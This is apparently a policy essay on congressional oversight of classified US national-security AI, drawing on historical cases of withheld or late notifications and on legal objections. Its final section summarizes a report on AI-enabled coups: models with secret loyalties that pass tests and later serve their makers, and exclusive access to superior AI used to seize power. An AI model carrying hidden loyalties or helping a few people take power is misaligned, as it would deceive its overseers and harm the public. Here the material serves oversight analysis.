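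A 1974 law required presidents to notify as many as eight congressional committees of covert actions. In 1980, Congress reduced this to the two intelligence committees. The CIA favored the change because fewer people would know. In return, Congress expected to learn of an operation before it began. The 1980 law also allowed presidents to notify only eight congressional leaders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* explains, and required them to report "in a timely fashion" when they gave no advance notice.

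The arrangement was in trouble by 1984, when the CIA mined harbors in Nicaragua. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote an angry letter asking CIA Director William Casey how senators could back the president's foreign policy "when we don't know what the hell he is doing" (Levin Center, *Portraits in Oversight*, 2022). Casey had mentioned the mines to the committee a month earlier, but only in one sentence of a long briefing. That sentence might legally count as notice, but Goldwater had not understood that the CIA was directly involved in what he considered an act of war.

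The Iran arms sales were a much clearer breach. On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the sales and kept them from Congress. He cited the operation's "extreme sensitivity and security risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Reagan 'Finding' That OKd Arms Sale* (1987). The law allowed him to protect a sensitive operation by telling only the eight leaders, but he told none of them. Congress learned of the sales about ten months later, in November 1986, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them.

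Reagan argued that the words "in a timely fashion" had given him enough discretion. Lloyd Cutler, President Carter's White House counsel when Congress wrote the law, disagreed. The phrase gave a president "a little leeway, but certainly not 12 or 18 months", he said in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway*, a press article from the time. Cutler explained that Congress had wanted advance notice and had added the phrase in case a president did not give it. He cited Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. Carter had planned to brief key lawmakers only once the operation was under way, a much shorter delay than Reagan's.

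The secrecy went well beyond a generous reading of the law. The congressional committees that investigated the affair found that a small group of senior officials believed their plans would be at risk if others knew about them. The officials told neither Congress nor the secretary of state what they were doing. When they risked exposure, they destroyed documents and lied to cabinet officials and Congress, according to extracts from the majority report in the Los Angeles Times (1987). A shorter reporting deadline would probably not have changed the behavior of officials willing to do this.

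Congress took nearly five years to reform the law. President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first version in 1990, and Conner notes in *Intelligence Oversight* that no president had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before. Bush signed a nearly identical bill on August 14, 1991. It banned retroactive findings like Reagan's.

The reform kept the open-ended phrase that Reagan had relied on. Members of Congress had wanted to require notice within 48 hours of the president's approval. Dick Cheney, then the secretary of defense, advised Bush to veto that requirement as an attack on the president's powers, according to the National Security Archive. To avoid such wording, bills on classified AI should set a deadline in hours or days for every notice, including those that officials may delay in an emergency.

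### The CIA program of 2001–2009

On June 23, 2009, CIA Director Leon Panetta learned from his subordinates about a counterterrorism program that the agency had begun after the September 11 attacks and never reported to Congress. CBS News' *Cheney Linked to Concealing CIA Project* reported that he ended it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. Later press reports described it as a plan to send small teams to kill al-Qaeda leaders.

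The New York Times, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Cheney, by then vice president, had ordered the CIA to withhold information about the program. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said, without naming anyone, that "instructions were given not to brief Congress", according to The Nation's *CIA's Panetta Owes Pelosi an Admission and an Apology*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program* reported that the agency had opened its own inquiry into why a series of senior officials had kept quiet.

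Officials had one plausible defense: the program never became operational. Stabroek News' *Cheney told CIA to withhold information* (2009), a Reuters story, attributes this account to intelligence and congressional officials. An agency cannot brief Congress on every idea its staff discuss. However, the law covered significant planned activities as well as current ones, and a plan to kill people abroad would surely be significant once the agency took it seriously. The law let the officials who ran the program decide when that had happened. The Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, would require reports on uses of AI that an agency is "considering", and officials could use the same uncertainty to delay them.

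The disclosure led to a broader dispute about whether the CIA had misled Congress. In May 2009, Panetta had publicly said that misleading Congress was not the agency's policy. Seven House Democrats asked him to correct that statement because he had since testified that top CIA officials had "concealed significant actions" from all members of Congress. Common Dreams' *CIA* (2009) quotes their letter.

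The House Intelligence Committee opened an inquiry that July. Its chairman, Silvestre Reyes, a Texas Democrat, wanted to examine how agencies kept Congress informed in general, according to the committee's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Committee Investigation*. The committee interviewed more than 35 people and reviewed thousands of pages of documents from all 16 intelligence agencies. It also looked at the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes, the agency's role in the downing of a missionary plane in Peru, and the NSA's compliance with its rules.

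The inquiry ended in November 2010. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Reyes Statement on Completion of Committee Investigation* (2010) says it examined 16 cases, across three administrations, in which agencies failed to give Congress "complete, timely, and accurate information". Reyes added that some individuals had not met the agencies' own standards, and that Congress had already enacted several of the recommendations, including changes to the rule on notifying only eight leaders.

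Government Executive's *Panel faults agencies on notification of secret activities* (2010) describes the investigation as led by Democrats, and Reyes acknowledged that members might disagree about specific findings. The committee classified the report, so the public cannot judge whether the 16 failures were serious or mostly clerical. The committee could probably have released a table of how long each delay lasted and what type of information it involved, without describing any of the programs.

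### Telephone records that few members read about

The executive branch reported the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records to the intelligence committees. It also offered information to the rest of Congress, though no law clearly required it to. In December 2009, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies gave both committees a classified paper on the program, which the committees could make available to every member of Congress. Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the program's legal basis, in early 2010.

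The department sent an updated paper on February 2, 2011, before another vote on renewal. In the cover letter to the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, assistant attorney general for legislative affairs Weich (2011) wrote that the paper covered the telephone program and a second bulk collection program under a different law. The department wrote the paper specifically to inform members outside the committee, according to Reason's *House Intel Committee Pressured to Explain Withholding of Key NSA Docs*.

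This time, the House committee decided not to share the paper with most House members, according to the International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican, confirmed this in a 2013 statement quoted in Techdirt's *Rep. Justin Amash*. Members who entered the House in 2011 had also missed the 2009 paper. *65 2010 House Freshmen Re-Authorized PATRIOT with No Notice of Section 215*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, counted 65 new members who voted for renewal.

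The phrase "no notice" may be too strong, because the House committee offered briefings instead of the document, according to the International Business Times' *NSA FISA Surveillance Programs*. The Senate committee let senators read the document by appointment and made expert staff available, though it is unclear how many came.

Members did not always attend the briefings they were invited to. Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House committee, said that "very few members" came to its quarterly staff briefings on counterterrorism, and that others had skipped briefings on the NSA's program. emptywheel's *Mike Rogers' Double Secret Invitation to Dance* (2013) quotes his remarks from The Washington Post. Rogers had a point about members' priorities, but his committee had withheld the most useful document from them.

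The executive branch later used the unread papers to defend the program. After Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, the Obama administration's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013) set out the legal case for it, arguing in part that Congress had been "on notice" of the program when it renewed the law without changes and had therefore accepted the government's interpretation. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument, partly because many members of Congress had not known about the program.

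A report can therefore weaken oversight if an agency can treat its delivery as consent to the program. Congress could prevent this by stating in any AI reporting law that receiving a report does not mean approving the program. The law should also say who may read the report. If a report goes only to a committee's leaders, they might withhold it from the colleagues who will vote on the program's budget.

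### The cyber memorandum of 2018

In 2018, President Trump issued a secret memorandum, NSPM-13, that made it easier for the military to carry out cyberattacks. It replaced an Obama directive under which the White House led a review by several agencies before an attack. The Pentagon's general counsel later said the new memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations.

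In February 2019, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee on emerging threats asked to see the memorandum to check that agencies still had to consult one another before an attack. The White House did not provide it. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said he could not recall the executive branch ever withholding such a significant document from Congress, according to Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019). A senior official replied that the administration kept Congress "appropriately informed" through briefings and documents.

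Some senators were satisfied with briefings. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, said he had received several and felt no need to read the memorandum. The briefings may have told him everything important, but someone who hears only an official's description of a rule cannot check whether the description is complete.

That July, the House added a demand for the memorandum to its version of the defense bill, and the NDAA that Trump signed in December required the administration to provide it. Members did not get to read it until early 2020, more than 17 months after it took effect, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum From White House on Cyber Policy*. Langevin, a critic of the administration, then said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place.

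The NDAA also required the Pentagon to send the defense committees, by March 1, a written summary of every named cyber operation in the previous calendar year. Langevin still wanted measures of whether the operations had worked, not only how many there had been. An AI report could easily have the same weakness if it listed deployments without error rates.

No existing reporting duty clearly covered the memorandum. The Pentagon already had to report certain cyber operations, but the committees wanted the president's instructions for approving them. Congress had also narrowed the definition of covert action. The U.S. Code classes clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which the covert action law does not cover.

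President Trump's 2026 memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, has a classified annex that could cause a similar dispute. The cyber case suggests that the defense committees should act before any refusal. They could add a clause to the NDAA requiring the White House to give them the annex, and any later changes to it, within a fixed number of days.

### Late reports to the defense committees

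There is no reliable figure for how many of the Pentagon's reports to Congress are late. In GAO's *Defense Management* (2022), officials said that the department did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in the subject depended on who was in charge. The department's tracking system could also show a punctual report as late, because staff sometimes failed to close an entry after delivering the report.

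The auditors found several reasons to expect delays. The Pentagon's legislative affairs office took three to six months to review new laws and assign each report. Officials in one part of the department told GAO they disputed between a quarter and half of their assignments. Offices often search new laws for their own duties without waiting to be assigned them, which helps, but a report could easily miss a 90-day deadline if it is unclear which of two offices is responsible for it.

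About two-thirds of the active requirements had no fixed due date because they depended on another event. The notice that the Pentagon must send after waiving its autonomous weapons rules is of this type. A committee can easily tell when an annual report is missing, but it would not know to expect a waiver notice unless it already knew about the waiver. GAO's review covered only unclassified reports and briefings, so it provides no direct evidence about classified ones.

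Late reporting appears to be common under related duties. According to Legis1, GAO found that the State Department was late in reporting nearly a third of the 311 international agreements and similar documents it sent to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. One agreement reached Congress about five months after officials concluded it.

The Pentagon has also been slow to review GAO's reports before publication. GAO found that it took an average of 54 days to check them for sensitive information and 74 days for security reviews, although the deadline was 30 days. The 74-day average covers only six reviews, so it could easily change. If resident AI inspectors worked for GAO, similar delays could hold up their public reports by two months. Congress could let the inspectors publish a brief notice that a report exists as soon as it goes for review.

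Late reports have often annoyed committees but brought no obvious penalty. The FY2016 NDAA required the Obama administration to submit its strategy against violent extremism in the Middle East by February 15, 2016. The administration missed the deadline, and Mac Thornberry, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, publicly criticized it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2026, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, accused the Pentagon of refusing to give members of both parties legally required briefings on military operations, according to Raw Story's *Dem blasts Pentagon during Hegseth hearing*. Both men were criticizing a president of the other party, but Thornberry could cite a missed deadline.

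### What separated compliance from failure

The table sorts the main cases by result. Some belong in more than one category.

| Case | What the law required | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946–1977 | Keep the joint committee fully and currently informed | Broad access, with some withholding in the 1950s | Mostly honored |
| Iran arms sales, 1986 | Advance notice, or notice "in a timely fashion" | Congress learned after about ten months, through the press | Withheld |
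| CIA program, 2001–2009 | Report significant activities, including planned ones | A new director disclosed it after about eight years | Withheld, possibly through a narrow reading |
| Telephone records, 2009–2011 | Inform the intelligence committees | The committees got the papers, but many House members did not see the 2011 one | Delivered but little used |
| Clandestine military cyber operations | Brief the defense committees | The law exempts them from covert action findings | Narrowly defined |
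| Cyber memorandum, 2018–2020 | No specific duty until the FY2020 NDAA | Members read it after more than 17 months | Withheld, then provided under a new law |
| Strategy against extremism, 2016 | Report by February 15 | The administration missed the date | Late |
| International agreements, 2023–2025 | Report to Congress on time | Nearly a third were late | Late in many cases |

These cases cannot show how often agencies comply. A proper notice about a secret program normally goes into a safe and nobody writes about it, while a violation may lead to hearings, leaks and books. Even the 16 cases in the House inquiry came from an investigation that was looking for failures. But some secret programs may still be undiscovered, so the true record could be better or worse than the public one.

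The wording of the duty explains little about whether officials obeyed it, since the joint committee and the intelligence committees had the same right to be fully and currently informed. It matters more whether the people responsible for reporting wanted the committee to know. In the Iran case, the president approved the secrecy, and in the CIA case, the vice president reportedly ordered it. Their subordinates had little reason to go against them by sending a report.

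Committees did better when they knew that a program or policy existed. The House could demand the cyber memorandum because national security adviser John Bolton had publicly announced the change in policy, but nobody could make such a demand about the CIA program. This is probably the best argument for a complete list of classified AI systems, even a very brief one, because committees could then ask about any entry that worried them.

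Congress also needed leverage. The joint committee could hold up a nomination, and the House put its demand for the cyber memorandum into a bill the president wanted to sign. Most of the AI bills give Congress no such leverage. A bar on funding would provide some, but less if a president was willing to break the spending law too.

The late reports seem to have more ordinary causes, such as confusion about who should write them. Set deadlines, a named official and a public delivery log would probably prevent many of these delays. They would not have prevented the deliberate delay in reporting the Iran sales.

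The telephone records case needs a different remedy, because the information had already reached Congress. Members who must go alone to a secure room to read a technical paper may reasonably decide to use their time for something else. For AI, the committees could let each member send a cleared aide to read the reports first, and could hold a closed session on the reports before voting on the program's funds. The joint committee's 20 specialists gave its members this kind of help, but most members who voted on the telephone program had no comparable support.

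## How strong are the security and constitutional objections?

None of the main objections rules out oversight of classified AI altogether. Two apply to some extent to any design: every additional person who knows a secret might leak it, and every report or inspection takes staff away from other work. The rest count mainly against particular designs. For example, the fear of slowing adoption is a good argument against making commanders wait for approval, and the president's power to fire officials is a good argument against relying on a new board. Neither is much of an argument against inspectors who work for Congress.

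### Leaks from Congress and from the executive branch

Presidents have some reason to distrust Congress with secrets. In November 1949, Edwin Johnson, a Colorado senator on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, said on television that American scientists wanted a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The hydrogen bomb was then a closely held secret. In 1976, the House voted to keep a committee's report on the intelligence agencies secret, but the journalist Daniel Schorr obtained a copy and gave it to The Village Voice, which published much of it.

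Members of Congress are also hard to punish for disclosing secrets. The Constitution protects what they say in legislative proceedings, so Senator Mike Gravel could read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971 without facing prosecution. An official who did the same could lose their clearance and go to prison.

Officials have sometimes blamed Congress for leaks they made themselves. Oliver North, a White House aide who helped run the secret arms sales to Iran, told Congress in 1987 that its members could not keep secrets. One of his examples was a leak about how US forces had intercepted a plane carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship Achille Lauro. Newsweek, which had published those details, then reported that North himself had supplied them.

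The people behind the largest known leaks of recent decades worked for the executive branch or its contractors. They include Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who posted intelligence documents in an online chat group. Nearly everyone the Justice Department has prosecuted for giving secrets to the press worked for the executive branch or its contractors too. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the timing of airstrikes in Yemen to a group chat that included a journalist, whom the national security adviser had added by mistake.

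This record is good evidence that Congress is not the main source of leaks, but it does not show that a typical member of Congress is more careful than a typical official. Roughly 4 million people hold clearances, and almost all of them work for agencies or contractors. If, for illustration, 2,000 people in Congress had similar access, one leak from Congress for every 2,000 from everyone else would mean that both groups leaked at the same rate per person. Nobody can calculate the true rates, because investigators seldom identify the leaker.

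For a particular AI program, the number of people who already have access matters more. Adding twenty overseers would increase that number by 1% in a program with 2,000 people, but by 50% in a program with 40. Congress could reasonably let fewer people examine the smaller program, as long as some of them understood the technology.

The administration is itself widening access to classified AI. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models across several secure networks, and to create a reserve of AI experts from outside government. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic under which cleared specialists already help test and secure commercial models. These people may well need access to do their jobs, but inspectors would need it too. A few dozen inspectors would probably add little to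 the risk the government has already accepted.

### What an adversary could infer from a summary

A summary can reveal a secret even if no single fact in it is secret. The executive order on classification allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts when the collection reveals something new. In January 2018, people found military bases in Syria and Afghanistan on a public map that the fitness company Strava had made from its users' exercise routes. The map did not name users, but in some deserts almost the only people recording their runs were foreign soldiers.

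A public account of an AI program could help an adversary. If an agency named the model it used, an adversary could buy access to the commercial version and practice fooling it, since an attack that works on one model often works on its close relatives. If the agency reported a sudden increase in tools for translating one language, an adversary might infer that it had found a new way to intercept messages in that language.

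Officials have also used this argument to withhold much less revealing information. The CIA disclosed the total intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998 but withheld the 1999 figure, arguing in part that a series of totals would reveal trends. Congress required publication in 2007, and the government has released the figure every year since without any obvious harm. This example supports publishing broad totals, such as the number of high-impact systems an agency uses, but gives much weaker support for publishing the error rate of a single targeting tool.

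The Pentagon itself announced the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements, so suppliers' names are less sensitive than they may seem. It would have a better case for hiding which company's model performs which task.

The inference argument applies mainly to published summaries. An adversary can't study a classified report to a committee unless someone leaks or steals it. Theft is a concern for a complete list of classified AI systems, because a spy would need to steal only one document. In 2015, the government discovered that hackers had stolen the background investigation records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, an executive agency. An AI list should therefore stay on a classified network, with the most sensitive programs under code names and their details stored elsewhere.

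### The race with China

The Trump administration's main objection is that review takes time the United States does not have. The White House argued in NSPM-11 that competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while bureaucracy held American agencies back. Basumallik and colleagues quote claims from Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

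Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The 15-day notice in Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, could take up half of that time. In a war, a two-week delay could matter a great deal if the new model could detect a type of drone that the old one missed.

But the Pentagon could send the notice while its engineers were still installing and testing the model. Small Wars Journal observes that NSPM-11 itself assumes safety work can proceed alongside adoption instead of holding it up at each step. Most reporting duties fit this approach. When the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons rules, the required notice cannot delay the weapon, because it is due up to 30 days after the waiver.

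There is also little public evidence that reporting to Congress has slowed military AI. The published text of NSPM-11 gives no example of a delay or estimate of the time lost. It orders agencies to close the gap between the models the public can use and those available to national security staff. Small Wars Journal reads this as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left troops behind the public in access to AI. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic, and a 15-day notice would have added less than 3% to that time, even if all work had stopped during the notice period.

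Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA already requires the Pentagon, when it writes one set of AI rules, to weigh the benefit of better security at its contractors against the harm of slowing AI development. Given the tone of Hegseth's strategy, Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the department will give security enough weight without persistent pressure from Congress.

The speed argument is much stronger against rules that require approval than against inspections, because inspectors who read logs and test models already in use would cause almost no delay. A presidential signature could take weeks, and the joint resolution that S. 4656 would require for most autonomous weapons could take months or never pass. Those delays may be worthwhile for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but they would make little sense for a translation tool.

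### Scarce staff

Few people at the Pentagon know how to test advanced AI, and some of them would have to help write the reports. Suppose there are 38 high-risk uses, the earlier guess, and the three people in the department's Responsible AI Division had to prepare a determination on each for senior officials to sign. If each determination took one specialist two weeks, the work would take more than half of the three people's time for a year. A fully staffed division of ten would spend about a sixth of its time on it.

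Oversight will always place some burden on agency staff, because even the best inspector has to interrupt people to ask questions, but the amount depends heavily on how the requirements are designed. A long essay on the department's approach to AI takes a lot of skilled work, and Congress may learn little from it. A table of error rates should take much less work if the agency already keeps proper logs, which it needs anyway to manage the system. Resident inspectors would also do much of the writing.

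Congress should repeal old reporting requirements when it adds new ones, as the Senate's intelligence bill, S. 4615, would do. Many Pentagon reports to Congress include an estimate of their preparation cost, which would help committees find the expensive ones that nobody reads.

### Companies that might share less

In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a central Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities as part of the FY2027 NDAA. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises government contractors, notes that no federal program yet monitors such incidents comprehensively. But it warns that AI companies may hesitate to share unfinished models if reporting requirements are this broad.

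The draft's very broad definition of an incident includes any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside its approved limits, or performs materially worse. A company that lets the Pentagon try an early model would expect many such events, since finding them is the purpose of the trial. If each one led to a report that could hurt its chances of winning a contract, the company might wait to share the model until it was finished, and the Pentagon would discover the problems later.

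The subcommittee anticipated some of these objections. Its program would accept protected disclosures from troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors, with procedures to protect proprietary and classified information. But Wiley Rein notes that the draft shields a company that reports in good faith only from contract penalties imposed "on the basis of that report alone." The Pentagon could arguably investigate a reported problem and then penalize the company for what it found.

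That is a reasonable power for a customer to have, and a complete shield would let a careless supplier escape the consequences of its mistakes by reporting them. Aviation offers a possible compromise. Since 1976, pilots have sent confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Congress could similarly protect reports on early AI trials and require ordinary reporting once a model goes into operational use.

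Companies also fear that Congress would pass their secrets to rivals or the press. The committees mostly need to know what went wrong, how serious it was and whether the Pentagon fixed it. They seldom need to know how a company trained its model, and the Pentagon could leave out those details unless a committee asked for them. Even if this fear led companies to share less, cleared inspectors could still use the government's own logs, so the objection applies much more to company reports than to inspections.

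### Who controls classified information?

The main constitutional objection relies on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, a security clearance, partly because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the civil service board hearing his appeal could not review the Navy's reasons. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's power to control access to national security information comes mainly from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

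Government lawyers have gone further, arguing that if the power comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot take it away by ordering officials to share secrets. In 1996, the Justice Department under President Clinton concluded that Congress may not give lower-ranking officials a right to disclose classified information to its members without authorization. Lawyers for a later president could make the same argument against a law that let inspectors take a targeting system's logs to Congress over the president's objection.

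But *Egan* did not involve a request from Congress. Blackmun also wrote that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," which suggests that a statute can change that. Congress had been making rules about secrets for decades before the case. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, created a category of secret nuclear information.

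The Supreme Court declined an early chance to settle the dispute. In 1987, Congress barred spending on certain secrecy agreements that could stop federal employees from giving information to its members. A district judge struck down the provision the next year as an intrusion on the president's powers. In 1989, the Court set that decision aside without ruling on the constitutional question, and told the judge not to decide it unless he had to.

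An older dispute is closer to the AI case because a company held the records. In 1976, a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked AT&T for help with national security wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to give either branch absolute authority over the letters and pressed them to negotiate, which they eventually did. If a committee could not get a copy of an AI contract from the Pentagon, it could subpoena the supplier, though it should expect a lawsuit and a long delay.

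*Egan* is most useful to an administration that wants to keep out a particular auditor. GAO's inspectors would need clearances, and a court would be very unlikely to order an agency to grant them. Congress could instead penalize the agency for stalling, for example by withholding part of a program's budget until the agency had cleared enough inspectors. The objection is much weaker against requiring an agency's head to report through official channels, a duty that presidents have tolerated in some form since the 1970s.

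### When must the president tell Congress?

In December 1986, a month after the Iran arms sales became public, the Justice Department gave President Reagan a legal defense for having hidden them. Charles Cooper, head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, started from the president's broad constitutional authority over foreign affairs. He noted that Congress had written the notification law to respect the constitutional powers of both branches. He concluded that the requirement to notify Congress "in a timely fashion" must leave the president with "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to do so.

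Cooper had a practical point about dangerous operations. A leak during hostage negotiations, for example, could get the hostages killed, and the president may know better than anyone when the danger has passed.

His legal argument is weaker. He relied heavily on *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations. But Congress had authorized what President Roosevelt did in that case, so the Court did not have to decide whether a president could defy a statute. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court upheld the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign governments but declined to endorse a much broader claim to control foreign policy.

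The opinion also applies poorly to most classified AI. A hostage negotiation may last a few weeks, but a targeting tool may run for years, and buying software is much more ordinary than secret diplomacy. A president might have a fair claim to delay notice of a cyberattack in progress, but would have little basis for delaying notice of the contract for the model used to plan it.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion still matters because agency lawyers normally follow the office, and the Justice Department does not appear to have withdrawn the opinion. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee that when he could not give notice in advance, he expected to give it within a few days, but that he might rely on his constitutional authority to wait longer. A president could still make that claim under a law with a fixed deadline, but officials could no longer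 present a delay of several months as a reasonable reading of "timely." The president would have to argue openly that the law was unconstitutional.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for a cleared board

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner without citing any of the causes the law required for removal. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

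Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame. This concern has some force for classified AI. Suppose a board could delay a weapon that the president considered vital. If the board was wrong and soldiers died as a result, neither voters nor the president could remove its members.

After Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2025, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that letting the president fire members at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee," according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief supporting the dismissed members on appeal.

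*Slaughter* does not clearly decide whether its ruling covers a board that only inspects and reports. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, which the majority considered plainly executive work. The justices declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and they cited an earlier case in which the Court had said that investigating and gathering information could count as helping Congress legislate. A cleared board without power to give orders could argue that its work counts as such help.

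Removal protection would be hard to defend for a board inside the executive branch. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), a preliminary order that suspended Walton's ruling, three D.C. Circuit judges noted that the statute places the privacy board in the executive branch and that its members report only to the president. They also found that the statute does not expressly limit removal, and they refused to infer a limit for a board that analyzes and advises but does not decide cases. Congress could add an express limit in a new law, but *Slaughter* makes it doubtful that the protection would survive.

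The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other ways for Congress to limit a president's influence over a commission, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before the commission acts. These rules could restrain an agency that regulates businesses, because they make it harder for the president's allies to act alone. They would be a mistake for a watchdog, as the privacy board's loss of its quorum showed. A cleared board needs rules that make it easier to act, such as one that lets any single member or the chief inspector publish a finding.

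Congress might still be able to give lower-ranking officials some protection from removal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court did not decide whether Congress can limit the removal of "inferior officers," who work under a superior whom the president appoints. A chief inspector might qualify. But the reasoning in *Slaughter* casts doubt on older rulings that allowed such limits, so Congress should not rely on them for a whole system.

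The safer course is to put the inspectors in GAO. The Supreme Court stated that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," so long as it does not impose them on the president. This supports auditors who gather facts for legislators. In an earlier decision, *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress cannot give the head of GAO power to carry out the laws, because Congress can remove that official. GAO's inspectors could therefore examine a targeting model and report that it was unsafe, but they could not order the Pentagon to switch it off.

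An administration might still argue that permanently stationing inspectors in a secret program would intrude on the president's authority. *Slaughter* concerned who may fire officials, not which documents Congress's own auditors may see, so that dispute would return to the unsettled questions around *Egan*. A president could keep GAO's inspectors out for some time but could not replace them with inspectors more favorable to the administration.

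### Congress's powers over money and the armed forces

The Constitution gives Congress strong powers of its own over the military. Only Congress can appropriate money, and it may not fund the army for more than two years at a time. It also raises the armed forces and makes rules for their "government and regulation." The Supreme Court has long held that Congress may investigate in order to legislate. Together, these powers make it hard to argue that Congress may fund a military AI system but has no right to information about it.

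They also give Congress leverage that *Slaughter* leaves intact. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that Congress might be unable to take back the powers it had given independent agencies, because a president who now controlled those powers would veto the attempt. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch’s Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, urges Congress to assert its full authority over the bureaucracy. Annual military funding is a promising place to do so, because the money runs out unless Congress provides more. A president can veto a defense bill that contains a reporting rule, but must then do without the rest of the bill or persuade Congress to pass another.

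In the FY2026 NDAA, Congress withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees material they had requested, according to the newsletter Executive Functions. The provision appeared amid a dispute over video of a military strike on an alleged drug boat. A similar penalty would be a good choice for late AI reports because it embarrasses the person responsible without taking equipment from troops.

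A funding bar on the AI system itself would be more powerful but also easier to challenge in court. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot use its control of federal spending to violate the Constitution, and the president commands the armed forces. If a missed report automatically shut down a missile defense system during an attack, the president would have a good argument that Congress had interfered with that command. The argument would be much weaker if the bar applied only to new purchases and deployments, with a short exception for emergencies.

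The courts might not settle such a dispute quickly, or at all, because judges often avoid conflicts between Congress and the president over national security. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, but the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute them, works for the president, and apparently nobody has ever been convicted under the act. If a president ignored a funding bar, Congress's most dependable response would be to cut the next year's budget, but that would require enough members to care about the missing report.

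## Would these proposals detect a secret arrangement between an AI company and a few officials?

Most of the proposals would probably miss a secret arrangement because they rely on the people who run a program to report it. A cleared inspector would have the best chance of finding one, and Adam Schiff's bill, S. 4402, would help if the AI searched raw surveillance data. Congress could improve the odds by also giving a role in oversight to the company, the officials who approve spending, and staff who notice something wrong. None of these checks would be reliable if the president and the company's leaders were both involved.

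### The report on AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, sets out the most serious version of this worry. It describes three ways advanced AI could help a few people seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. Someone at an AI company could build a model with a secret loyalty, which behaves normally in tests and later serves its maker. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning strategy, designing weapons, persuading people or breaking into computers.

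A secret arrangement with officials would mainly create exclusive access. The company has the model, and the officials have what it lacks: classified data, legal authority and a way to keep other people out.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that AI companies write rules against using their models to seize power, check the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The Pentagon now has eight AI companies on its classified networks. Having several suppliers does not prevent a secret arrangement, because the officials need only one willing company, but it may reduce the officials' advantage if other agencies have models that are nearly as good.

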